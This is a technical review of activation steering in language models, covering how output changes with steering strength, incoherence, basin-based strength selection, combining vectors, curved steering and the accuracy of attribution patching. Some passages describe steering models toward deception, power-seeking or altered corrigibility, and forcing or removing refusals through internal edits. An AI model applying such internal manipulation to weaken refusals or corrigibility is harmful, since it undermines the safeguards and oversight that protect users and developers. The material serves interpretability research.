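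The tokens that dominate at large strengths depend on which layer is steered. Steering toward medicine in middle and late layers led to tokens such as "cardiovascular" and "clinical", while steering in early layers led to related tokens less often. The limit W · LN(v) suggests why, since it applies the unembedding directly to the normalized v, and a direction that represents a concept in an early layer may not correspond to that concept's words at the output. The dominant tokens generally had extreme values of M only when the experimenters steered the final layer. The simplified model therefore predicts the shape of the curves better than it predicts which tokens dominate.

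The share of sampled texts that expressed the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength increased, though less reliably for early layers, for Llama 2 and for harder concepts such as lying. Some curves rose early and dipped before rising again. When Gemma 3 1B was steered toward evil, the language model judging the texts counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and giving it a stricter prompt removed most of the early spike. In other cases, punctuation became the most probable token over a range of strengths.

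These curves cannot show whether a network has plateaus. The simplified model has no layers after the edit to dampen or remove the push, so any flat stretch it produces comes from the softmax. It therefore cannot reproduce the plateaus that appear in late-layer activations after a push near the bottom of a network. The large-α limit does apply to real transformers, but it describes only the part of the curve where the push is very large.

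### When the text falls apart

The judge in these experiments counted any word related to the concept, even in text that made no sense. A curve based on this criterion can stay high after the text has become useless. When judges also assess how well the text expresses a trait, the curve often comes back down.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15, with coefficients from 1 to 20, toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, personas, writing styles, public figures and misaligned behaviours such as deception. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. Trait expression rose and then fell, peaking at low to moderate coefficients. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at large coefficients. A few behaviours, mostly style and formatting, benefited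 from stronger steering, perhaps because text can keep its format after it stops making sense.

Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence across all trials, compared with about 88 when Bas and Novak asked the model in a prompt to take on the behaviour. Their ranking of behaviours is less certain. Personas peaked higher than personality traits when the coefficient varied, but averaged lower in the comparison with prompting (67.1 against 90.8).

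They also found that vectors built from more examples kept working at larger coefficients. In their test with a vegan persona, the score peaked at low coefficients when the vector came from a small set of examples, but kept rising when it came from a larger set. The difference between the positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples, so the same coefficient may have produced a shorter push, which could explain part of this result.

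Responses can quickly become incoherent as steering strength increases. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 responses from Qwen3.5-27B passed a coherence threshold at a steering strength of 1, but only 63 passed at 3 and 4 at 5.

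## What do steering methods assume about the response?

People who steer a model usually add one vector at one strength. They try a few strengths, keep the one that works best, and use it for every prompt. The procedure relies on four assumptions about the response:

- A small push has a small effect.
- The effect grows with strength.
- The same strength suits every input.
- Vectors combine by addition, so adding two of them gives both effects.

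Plateaus, sharp boundaries and saturation conflict with these assumptions, but steering often works anyway. How badly each assumption fails depends on the range of steering strengths and on which output is measured.

### Small pushes

If a plateau surrounds the starting activation, weak steering should have no visible effect, and the text should start to change where the plateau ends. An experiment in Qwen 3 tested this by rotating activations toward contrastive directions to steer English prompts toward Mandarin. The generated text began to change at about the same angle as the late-layer activations. The share of Mandarin tokens peaked at about 80% near 20°, roughly where the response curve also peaked. Sampling can hide a weak effect in generated text, but it can't flatten the L2 distance between activations, so the matching onsets suggest that the plateau itself delays the effect. This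 result was reported in a short reply to a reader, without a plot, and steering success reportedly varied with the input and the concept.

A sharp onset in behaviour is weaker evidence of a plateau when the behaviour is a choice between options. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports steering which tool a model calls. In eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, accuracy rose steeply and crossed the halfway mark at strengths between 0.50 and 0.61. If the vector is the difference between the mean activations for two tools, a linear readout would also switch at about 0.5, because that is the midpoint between the two means.

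*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) found that the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on commonsense and maths questions rose gradually with steering strength and began to fall at 0.5. But it tested only six strengths, and an average over many questions can look smooth even if each question has its own threshold.

### Stronger pushes

The effect of steering grows with strength only up to a point. Output probabilities level off, and scores for how well a text expresses a trait often fall once the text becomes incoherent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore suggest first finding the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that gives the fullest expression of the concept while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit.

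Steering causes side effects well before the text becomes incoherent. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used a language model to score how clearly each answer expressed a concept, and also measured fluency, knowledge, maths, instruction following, bias and safety. Concept scores and side effects generally both increased with steering strength. On the larger model, one learned method raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2 but worsened the other measures by an average of 0.12 after normalisation. No activation steering method achieved a higher concept score than a well-written prompt without also having larger side effects.

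Steering strength may not directly cause all this damage. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) steered the attention queries of Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a token attends to. As strength grew, the model paid less attention to important tokens and quickly became less useful. Projecting the steering vector to protect that attention slightly weakened the steering effect but kept the model useful at every strength tested. At least in this set-up, much of the loss in usefulness came from a preventable change in attention.

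### One strength for every input

A steering strength that works at one layer can be wrong at another. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a strength of 1 was enough to change the output language of Llama 3.1 8B at early layers, where the score combining language and relevance exceeded 80%. Around layer 20, the best strength was 5. Strong steering made the text incoherent at early layers but not at late ones. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that later layers encode language in a more modular way. The growth of the residual stream probably also contributes, since adding a fixed vector changes the direction of a longer activation less.

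The choice of tokens matters even more. These are the largest strengths used in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*:

| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| Every generated token | 50 | 80 |
| Every prompt and generated token | 3 | 3 |

For Llama, the range is about 27-fold, so readers can infer little about how hard the push was from a strength reported without the layer and the tokens.

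*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* states the strength as a fraction of each token's activation length, which solves part of the problem. If the vector is perpendicular to every activation, a given fraction turns them all by the same angle. But one activation may lie closer to a boundary than another, so the same angle can be too large for one and too small for the other. The suitable strength also differs between vectors. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that a uniform strength produced gibberish for some sparse autoencoder features and was too weak for others.

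### Choosing the strength by basin

Finlayson and colleagues argue that steering works by moving an activation from one low-speed basin to another, and that it fails when the vector stops short of the target basin or overshoots it. They first tested this on refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They asked a harmless question, "Why is the sky blue?", and moved only the activation at the first token of the response into the basin where activations from refusals normally lie. The model refused, and the activations at later tokens then mostly fell in the refusal basin too.

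Refusal steering usually applies a weaker push at every token, whereas this result shows that one well-placed push can change a whole reply. It doesn't show that the basin holds the model in place afterwards, because text that begins as a refusal also makes later tokens likely to continue it. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) applies the same idea more generally by steering only the last input token or the first few tokens.

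For a quantitative test, Finlayson and colleagues steered English text toward Chinese at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each activation, they found the speed minimum in the steering direction and set the strength to reach it, up to a maximum. If the only other minimum lay in the opposite direction, which often happened when the output was already Chinese, they did not steer. For the fewer than 0.5% of activations with no other minimum, they used a tuned fixed strength. They compared this method with three others on 10,000 tokens each from Wikipedia and general web text. They tuned the fixed strength on 1,000 Wikipedia activations, so the web text tested how well each method carries over to new material.

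| How the strength was chosen | Non-Chinese top token, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese top token, web text | Chinese top token, web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the language means, unscaled | 17.2% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| One tuned strength | 11.2% | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Speed minimum for each activation | 10.6% | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each activation (oracle) | 4.4% | 3.9% | 82.4% |

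The remaining top tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. The oracle is designed to minimise non-Chinese output using full knowledge of the result, so it is an upper bound and not a usable method. Choosing a strength by basin closed about 37% of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle on web text, but only 9% on Wikipedia. It therefore helps most where the fixed strength was tuned on a different kind of text. On web text, tuning the fixed strength cut non-Chinese output by 10.6 percentage points, and choosing by basin cut it by only another 1.6.

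These figures are for single next-token predictions on a concept with unusually clear basins, so they don't show how much the method would improve long answers or subtler behaviours.

Other adaptive rules don't account for basins. *One Token Can Be Enough* describes a rule that compares the next-token probabilities with and without a strong trial push, and steers weakly wherever the difference is small. Plateaus make this risky, because a small difference can mean either that the text already fits the target or that the trial push stopped before the boundary and the token needs a stronger one. Another rule uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, and steers more strongly when the probe's score is low.

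### Inputs that move the wrong way

No choice of positive strength helps if the vector points the wrong way for a particular input. Braun measured how often this happens in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets of two-option questions about behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun built a contrastive vector from 250 examples and measured its effect on 500 other questions. On average, the vectors raised the logit of the intended answer relative to the other answer, but they lowered it for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

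Braun considered two explanations. The differences between paired activations might vary in length, so that a single steering strength would be too large for some inputs and too small for others, or they might point in different directions. The lengths varied by similar proportions in datasets that were easy to steer and datasets that were hard to steer, but the directions agreed much better in the easy ones. The steering vector is the average of all the differences, so it is shorter when they point in different directions and partly cancel. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable, where the differences largely cancelled. If all the differences in a dataset had equal length, these ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities with the steering vector of about 0.5 and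 below 0.25.

Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions or worked examples, but none solved the problem. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities with each other as low as 0.07, yet they worked about equally well overall and mostly succeeded on the same datasets. Braun concludes that one direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. This fits the finding that the most effective local direction for a concept changes from text to text.

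Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the positive and negative activations were clearly separated along the vector, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between separation and success across 50 behaviours. Braun measured separation as the distance between the two groups divided by the spread within them, whereas the later study used only the size of the difference. That is a weaker predictor, because two groups can be far apart and still overlap if each is widely spread. The studies also differed in how they measured success, with Braun using logits on two-option questions and the later study using scores for written answers.

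### Adding several vectors

The simplest way to make a model both answer in German and be brief is to add a steering vector for each. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) tested such combinations in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Pairs of vectors usually produced both effects when each vector was injected at its own best layer, with its own strength. Three vectors at once worked only partly. The pairs that combined well were nearly perpendicular, and combinations became less reliable as the cosine similarity rose. Earlier studies had given mixed results, and Kang and colleagues suggest that badly chosen layers and strengths explain much of the disagreement.

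Steering vectors for related traits can overlap a lot. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine similarity c, their sum has a component of 1 + c along each of them. Adding the concise and expert vectors at that length would therefore give each trait 55% of the intended push, and adding the casual and empathetic vectors would give each 146%.

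Perpendicular vectors don't combine perfectly either, because normalisation makes them share a fixed length. Suppose h, v₁ and v₂ are mutually perpendicular and equally long. After normalisation to unit length, h + v₁ has a component of 1/√2 = 0.71 along v₁. Adding v₂ reduces that component to 1/√3 = 0.58. Injecting the vectors at different layers doesn't avoid this dilution, since the first vector stays in the stream unless later layers cancel it. Blends of feature directions also seem to need a slightly larger push than single directions.

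One remedy is to keep the simple vectors but vary the strength of each with context. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) does this with jointly trained gates. Compared with constant strengths, the gates preserved more of the model's general knowledge and kept its activations closer to those of a model given the same instructions in a prompt.

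### Does steering restore a natural state?

A contrastive vector comes from activations the model produces when it shows a behaviour, so steering with it might be expected to put the model back into that state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tested this with function vectors. The experimenters gave Qwen and Llama models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then tried to restore the correct behaviour by changing the residual stream at the last token.

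The reference intervention replaces the last token's activation with the one from the correctly ordered prompt, at the chosen block and every later block. The table gives the effect of the other interventions on the log-probability margin of the right answer, as a share of the reference effect.

| Intervention at one block | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
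| Function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at its tuned strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |

The tuned vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Since the natural activation did almost nothing, steering in these two settings can't be working by restoring the natural state at that block. The natural activation probably had so little effect because the examples were still in the prompt. Later blocks keep reading the shuffled answers from earlier tokens, so wrong information soon replaces a single correct activation at the last token. The experiments don't rule out that the relevant state lies at other tokens or forms in later layers.

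This result doesn't demonstrate a plateau. If the effect were proportional to the vector's length, a vector 77 times longer would have an effect of 0.54 in Qwen, which matches the measurement, and 0.44 in Llama, about half the measured effect. The numbers are too small for an exact comparison, but they are compatible with a weak, steady response in Qwen and a moderately accelerating one in Llama.

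Large vectors can also change an answer without carrying the intended concept. In Llama, other vectors of the same length as the function vector had little or no positive effect, but in Qwen, three other structured directions worked at least as well as the function vector (0.61 to 0.67), and a random one reached 0.18. When the experimenters kept the task but changed which labels stood for which answers, the unsteered models adapted, but part of the steering effect still favored the old labels.

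By contrast, the same paper's state-tracking edits behave like a change of state. Changing 16 dimensions at one token made the model compute its next state from the false state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Random edits of the same kind did so in about 2% of cases. A function vector also produced the target answer in 64% of held-out cases in the first version, but at most 13% of its squared length lay in those 16 dimensions, so similar answers can come from quite different internal changes.

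*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation that a prompt could produce. The theorem rules out exact matches but doesn't establish how far the steered activation is from the natural ones, so it can still be in the same basin as one of them.

### Curved paths

If natural activations lie on a curved surface, a straight push moves them off it, and a curved path might not. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) maps activations into a space built from polynomial combinations of their coordinates, shifts them there along the difference between two class means, and maps the result back. It then restores the part of each activation that the mapping discarded. A step of fixed size in the new space becomes a push whose length and direction depend on the activation.

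The table compares this method with linear steering in Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The upper rows give the increase in the probability of choosing the target behaviour, in percentage points, and the lower rows give the increase in a judge's score out of 100.

| Target | Llama, curved | Llama, linear | Phi, curved | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
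| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The curved method did better than linear steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. For open-ended writing, linear steering did better in four, the curved method in three, and one was a tie. The multiple-choice results for Phi may overstate the curved method's advantage, because linear steering changed them by at most 2.9 points while raising the model's trait scores by at least 61. Linear steering might have done better at a different layer.

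In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for each value of a concept, such as each day of the week. They then steered from one value to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. The days form a circle at layer 28, and months, letters and ages lie along curves. Steering along the curve moved the model's answer through the days in order. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any day.

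The geometry of a circle may explain this. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% as far from the centre as a real day, so little information about the day remains there. The sudden jump also resembles what Janiak and colleagues saw when activations crossed between two stable regions.

Averaged over the four tasks, the outputs along the straight line were 2.8 times as far from the model's natural outputs as those along the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the reverse direction by searching for activations that would make the answers change in the natural order. The paths they found were closer to the fitted curve than a straight line was. But the concepts in these tasks have an obvious order and only a few answers, and nobody knows the corresponding curve for honesty or refusal.

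### The case for a fixed vector

Linear steering often works despite these problems. In the tool-calling experiments, the eight larger instruction-tuned models stayed accurate at every tested strength above the steep rise, and accuracy remained high with 15 to 150 tools to choose from. Smaller models mostly needed stronger pushes. These tests used only 20 pairs per point. Kang and colleagues found that single vectors for language and brevity worked reliably in all four models once they had chosen a suitable layer and strength. A coarse target, such as another language, may have a basin wide enough for many strengths to reach.

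A fixed vector also takes little compute, since it needs only one addition per steered token. Curved steering needs a mapping and an approximate inverse at each generated token, and Raval and colleagues built their datasets for it from 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per attribute. The basin method has to search for a speed minimum for every activation. Unlike prompting, a fixed vector lets users adjust the steering strength continuously. Yang and colleagues found that this made strong expression of a concept possible but caused more side effects.

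## When does a first-order approximation hold?

Tuning a steering strength by trial and error doesn't require knowing how the response grows with strength. Other methods assume that the response is proportional to the change in activation. They compute the Jacobian at one activation and use it in place of the network. This takes far fewer runs, but the predictions are accurate only over the range where the response is linear.

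### Gradient-based attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component it tests, which is slow in a model with thousands of them. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates the effects of all components from a single backward pass, the computation that produces gradients. Let a be a component's activation in one run, a + δ its activation in another run, and M a readout such as the log-probability of the correct token. The true effect is Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a), and the estimate is

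Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ), with |Φ(δ)| ≤ L‖δ‖³/6

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M at a, and L limits how fast H changes along the way.

A first-order approximation can underestimate or overestimate an effect. *AtP* (2024) shows that it misses real effects when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, because the softmax is nearly flat there. The paper corrects this by computing the change in attention weights exactly and approximating only the rest of the network. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) also found overestimates, with estimates that were on average about twice the true effects and explained only 27% of their variance. In the outlier it examined, the response grew more slowly as the patch got larger, so the initial gradient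 was too steep.

Zhang and Wang measured these errors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the name task, the model has to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence, and they swapped the names. In the fact task, they replaced one token of a factual prompt with a random token. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and divided it by the range of true effects.

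| Model and task | Gradient only | With the Hessian term | Hessian term, in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Across all 14 combinations of model and task, the error of the plain gradient ranged from 7% to 69%. Most of this error came from the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

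The Hessian term helped a lot with names but very little with facts. Averaging the gradient over enough steps along the patch should remove the error, because the average gradient along the whole path times δ equals the true change exactly. But averaging over ten steps still left a 64% error for facts in Pythia-410M, possibly because the output changes over a stretch shorter than one step, as it would at a sharp boundary. Measuring M at many points along the path for a few of these components would test this.

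Zhang and Wang also propose a warning signal, the size of the Hessian term divided by the size of the estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a value above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2, the signal flagged an attention head that ranked 7th by true effect and 27th by attribution patching. Correcting a flagged head in five steps takes ten backward passes per prompt, whereas patching it exactly takes about one forward pass, so exact patching looks like the better choice for a short list of flagged heads.

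### A gradient taken on a flat stretch

When the token's probability follows p = σ(−6 + α), its gradient at α = 0 is p(1 − p) = 0.0025, so the first-order estimate for a push of 8 is a rise of 0.02. The true rise is 0.88. At the steepest point, where the gradient is 0.25, the estimate for the same push is a rise of 2, which is impossible for a probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a similar example from the saturated end of a curve, where the output has changed by 0.993 but the gradient is only 0.034.

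Measuring the logit solves this problem, because the logit rises by exactly 1 per unit of α. It doesn't help when the flat stretch arises inside the network. Consider two successive layers that each apply the map g(u) = 3u² − 2u³ to the position u of an activation between two texts. A complete swap moves both u and the output from 0 to 1. But near u = 0 the output is about 27u⁴, so its first and second derivatives are zero at u = 0, as are those of any logit that depends linearly on it.

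| Estimate of the change | Probability, α from 0 to 8 | Two layers of g, u from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | 0.02 | 0 |
| Gradient and Hessian term at the start | 0.10 | 0 |
| Gradient and Hessian term, in five steps | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| True change | 0.88 | 1 |

The warning signal works in both cases, since it is about 4 for the probability and Zhang and Wang's rule sets it to infinity when the estimate is zero. But the single-step correction fixes neither estimate, because it still uses only information from the starting point. The five-step version works because some of its steps start on the slope.

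Attribution patching should therefore be least accurate when the patch replaces the whole residual stream vector at the last token, because this moves the activation from one text's flat region to another's. Zhang and Wang tested attention heads, neurons and MLP outputs, which usually make up a smaller part of the stream.

### Weight changes as activation shifts

Changing a model's weights changes its activations, so a small weight change might be equivalent to adding a vector. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* works this out for the gated MLP that most current models use:

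GLU(h) = W_d (φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

Here φ is the activation function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Adding a small Δh to the input changes the output by

W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h ⊙ W_g Δh + φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u Δh]

plus terms that grow with the square of Δh. Changing the weights gives the same expression with (ΔW_g)h in place of W_g Δh and (ΔW_u)h in place of W_u Δh, plus one extra term from the change in W_d. The neglected terms grow with the square of the weight change.

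The resemblance is inexact because a single Δh would have to satisfy W_g Δh = (ΔW_g)h and W_u Δh = (ΔW_u)h at once, and these are usually far more equations than Δh has entries. Adding a vector after the MLP can reproduce the change for any one input, but the required vector depends on h. The paper's steering method therefore learns shifts that depend on the input and applies them after the whole block. Its accuracy was on average within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, and it trained 0.04% as many parameters. This doesn't show that the first-order formula holds for large changes, because training fits the full shift directly.

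Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, do rely on the formula for large changes. They start from LoRA adapters, which are small trained additions to a model's weights, and scale adapter k by a factor s_k. They then approximate the activation at a layer by

h(s) ≈ h(0) + Js

where J contains the derivatives with respect to s at s = 0. The length of the error is at most ½‖s‖² times the summed size of the second derivatives along the way. Averaging J over many prompts gives one fixed steering vector per adapter.

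In tests of three writing styles in three models, these vectors produced the requested style 46.4% of the time. The best other steering method reached 30.3% and ordinary contrastive vectors 27.4%. The adapters reached 79.9%, but they acted on all layers while the vectors acted on only one, so the gap doesn't measure the approximation error alone. Kunda and colleagues also gave the adapters extra terms that reduce the second derivatives. This raised the result from 55.4% to 64.7% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B but by less than 2 points in Mistral-7B and Gemma-4-E2B.

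Factual editing is a more drastic weight change. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) alters one MLP matrix W so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), with r = v − Wk

where k is the matrix's input for the subject, v the output that the editor wants, and C the covariance of ordinary inputs. For another input k′, the output changes by

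ΔW k′ = r · (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The edit adds the fixed vector r, with a strength of 1 for the edited subject and near 0 for inputs that don't resemble it. This is exact at the MLP's output for any size of r. Only the later layers can make the effect disproportionate to the change.

These edits can be very large. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME amplifies the signal at the edited layer 35-fold in GPT-2 XL. MEMIT, a related method, spreads smaller changes over several layers. With both methods, attention in later layers contributed much more than in the unedited model, so those layers did not pass the edit on unchanged. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), the edited matrix's norm grew exponentially with the number of MEMIT edits, because larger weights led to larger target vectors, which enlarged the weights further. Rescaling each target to a length measured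 on the original model breaks this loop.

Neither result shows how the effect of a single edit depends on its size. One could test this by multiplying r by factors from 0 to 2 and plotting the logit of the new answer. The plot would show whether edits have a plateau and whether ROME goes far past the end of that plateau.

### Evidence that transformers are locally linear

Despite these failures, linear models have predicted the effects of small pushes very well. Nettasinghe and Joseph (*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, 2026) studied three sizes of GPT-2 on ten classification datasets covering sentiment, toxicity and similar properties. They kept the activations of all earlier tokens fixed and computed how each block responds to small changes at the last token. They compressed these responses into a linear model with only 32 dimensions, one of which was the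 contrastive direction for the dataset's concept.

The linear model predicted how much a push at each layer would move the final activation along the concept direction. To check these predictions, Nettasinghe and Joseph added and subtracted 0.1 units of the concept direction before each block of the real model and halved the difference between the results. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects across layers was 0.77 for GPT-2 small, 0.81 for GPT-2 medium and 0.995 for GPT-2 large. Agreement remained high for pushes between 0.01 and 0.5. Spreading a push over the layers according to the linear model often took two to five times less energy (the sum of squared strengths) than spreading it evenly.

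These correlations come from a lenient test. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that were all half the true size would still score 1. The test also subtracts the effect of the negative push from that of the positive one, which cancels any quadratic error. The trend with size comes from three models in one family. Nettasinghe and Joseph call their linear model "deliberately local" and recommend checking every intervention in the full network.

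In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) use Jacobians to steer. They compute one Jacobian per block, at the average activation of prompts that show the desired behaviour. They then use the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control engineering, to turn these Jacobians into a rule for what to add at each layer. The rule keeps activations close to a target while limiting the size of the corrections. Because it uses the actual activation at every layer, it can correct errors from earlier layers.

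Their bound on the distance e_k from the reference path at layer k is

‖e_k‖ ≤ ‖Φ_{k,1}‖ ‖e_1‖ + Σ ‖Φ_{k,i+1}‖ (‖ε_i‖ + ½ L_i ‖e_i‖²)

with the sum running over the earlier layers i. Φ_{k,j} is the product of the controlled Jacobians from layer j to layer k − 1, ε_i arises because average activations don't form a path that the model would actually follow, and the term with L_i is the linearisation error. If the controlled Jacobians shrink deviations, early errors fade. The bound held at every layer of Gemma-2-2B in ten test runs. But Skifstad and colleagues estimated L_i from the largest error in a sample, so it is not a guarantee for every prompt. With Japanese or adversarial prompts, the bound became looser, though the actual tracking stayed stable.

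They reuse the same Jacobians for every prompt, so they also tested how much Jacobians differ between prompts. They sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared the directions in which the blocks respond most strongly, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. Similarity was about 0.8 in early and late layers, but in the middle layers it was around 0.5 even for prompts on the same topic. Three other models gave similar results.

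The method reduced the share of toxic continuations from 5.1% to 0.12% in Llama 3 8B without lowering its score on a general knowledge test. A simpler controller with the same targets but no Jacobians reached 0.66%. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, the two methods did about equally well at moderate strengths. The simpler controller cut toxicity from 40% to 2.7% with 54% of word pairs distinct (a rough measure of coherence), while the Jacobian method cut it to 3.7% with 58% distinct. Near 1% toxicity, the simpler controller's text was much more repetitive, with 27% of word pairs distinct against 55% for the Jacobian method. The Jacobians therefore seem to help most when the steering is strong.

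### Why flat regions and linear models are compatible

The two lines of research test different sizes of push and different parts of the network:

| | Push | Layers between push and readout | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettasinghe and Joseph | 0.01 to 0.5 units along a concept direction | All that remain | Position along the concept direction at the end |
| Skifstad and colleagues | Deviation from an average activation, corrected at every layer | One at a time | Activation after each block |
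| Heimersheim and Mendel | Rotation by up to 180° | All that remain | KL divergence |
| Janiak and colleagues | Complete move to another prompt's activation | All that remain | L2 distance after the last layer |

In GPT-2 small, a push of 0.5 rotates an early-layer activation by at most 0.5°, while the plateau for random directions extended to about 40°. So every push that Nettasinghe and Joseph tested was probably well inside the plateau, where the last-layer activations still change in proportion to the push.

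A linear map can describe this region well because the network responds strongly in only a few directions, as the low effective rank of Llama 3.1 8B's Jacobian shows. A 32-dimensional model can capture the directions that matter near an activation, but it does not show where the plateau ends. For GPT-2 Large, the linear model predicted small responses almost perfectly, while Shinkle and Heimersheim found jumps between plateaus, where MLP sensitivity peaks.

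Two activations can also have similar Jacobians and still have a boundary between them. The map g is flat at u = 0 and u = 1 and steep halfway between, so comparing Jacobians at natural activations would show perfect agreement and miss the steep part.

The approximation is also easier one block at a time, because much of each block's map is the identity, which is exactly linear. A controller that measures the activation after every block can also correct each small error before it grows. This may be why Skifstad and colleagues can steer strongly with linear formulas, even though a single linear map for the whole network would miss the boundary.

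Larger models gave better linear predictions in one study and sharper boundaries in the other. These results are compatible if flat regions become more uniform as boundaries become narrower. Adding layers to the map g would produce both changes. One could test this directly in models of several sizes by computing the Jacobian at the start of one of Janiak and colleagues' paths and recording where along the path its prediction is first off by 10%.

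### Steering vectors with the same effect

If the response were linear, experiments on outputs couldn't identify a unique steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, consider a vector v₀ in the null space of the Jacobian J from the activation to the logits. Since Jv₀ = 0,

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and steering with v + v₀ gives the same logits as steering with v. A successful steering vector therefore doesn't have to be the direction that the model itself uses for the concept.

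The proof assumes that the linear approximation holds at the steering strengths people use. It also needs a v₀ that lies in the null space for every prompt, but J changes with the prompt, and Shafran and Geva found that the most sensitive directions differ greatly between texts. J may also have no exact null space, because an added vector passes straight through to the final layer unless later blocks cancel it. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that 86 to 94% of dimensions are inert, but they based this on how activations vary rather than on the Jacobian, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown that the two match.

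The main experiment steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B toward five traits, such as politeness, by adding a steering vector v, with and without an additional random vector perpendicular to v. Classifiers scored the generated text. Adding the random vector changed the scores by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. But the random vectors had length 1, and v was a raw difference of means, which is probably much longer.

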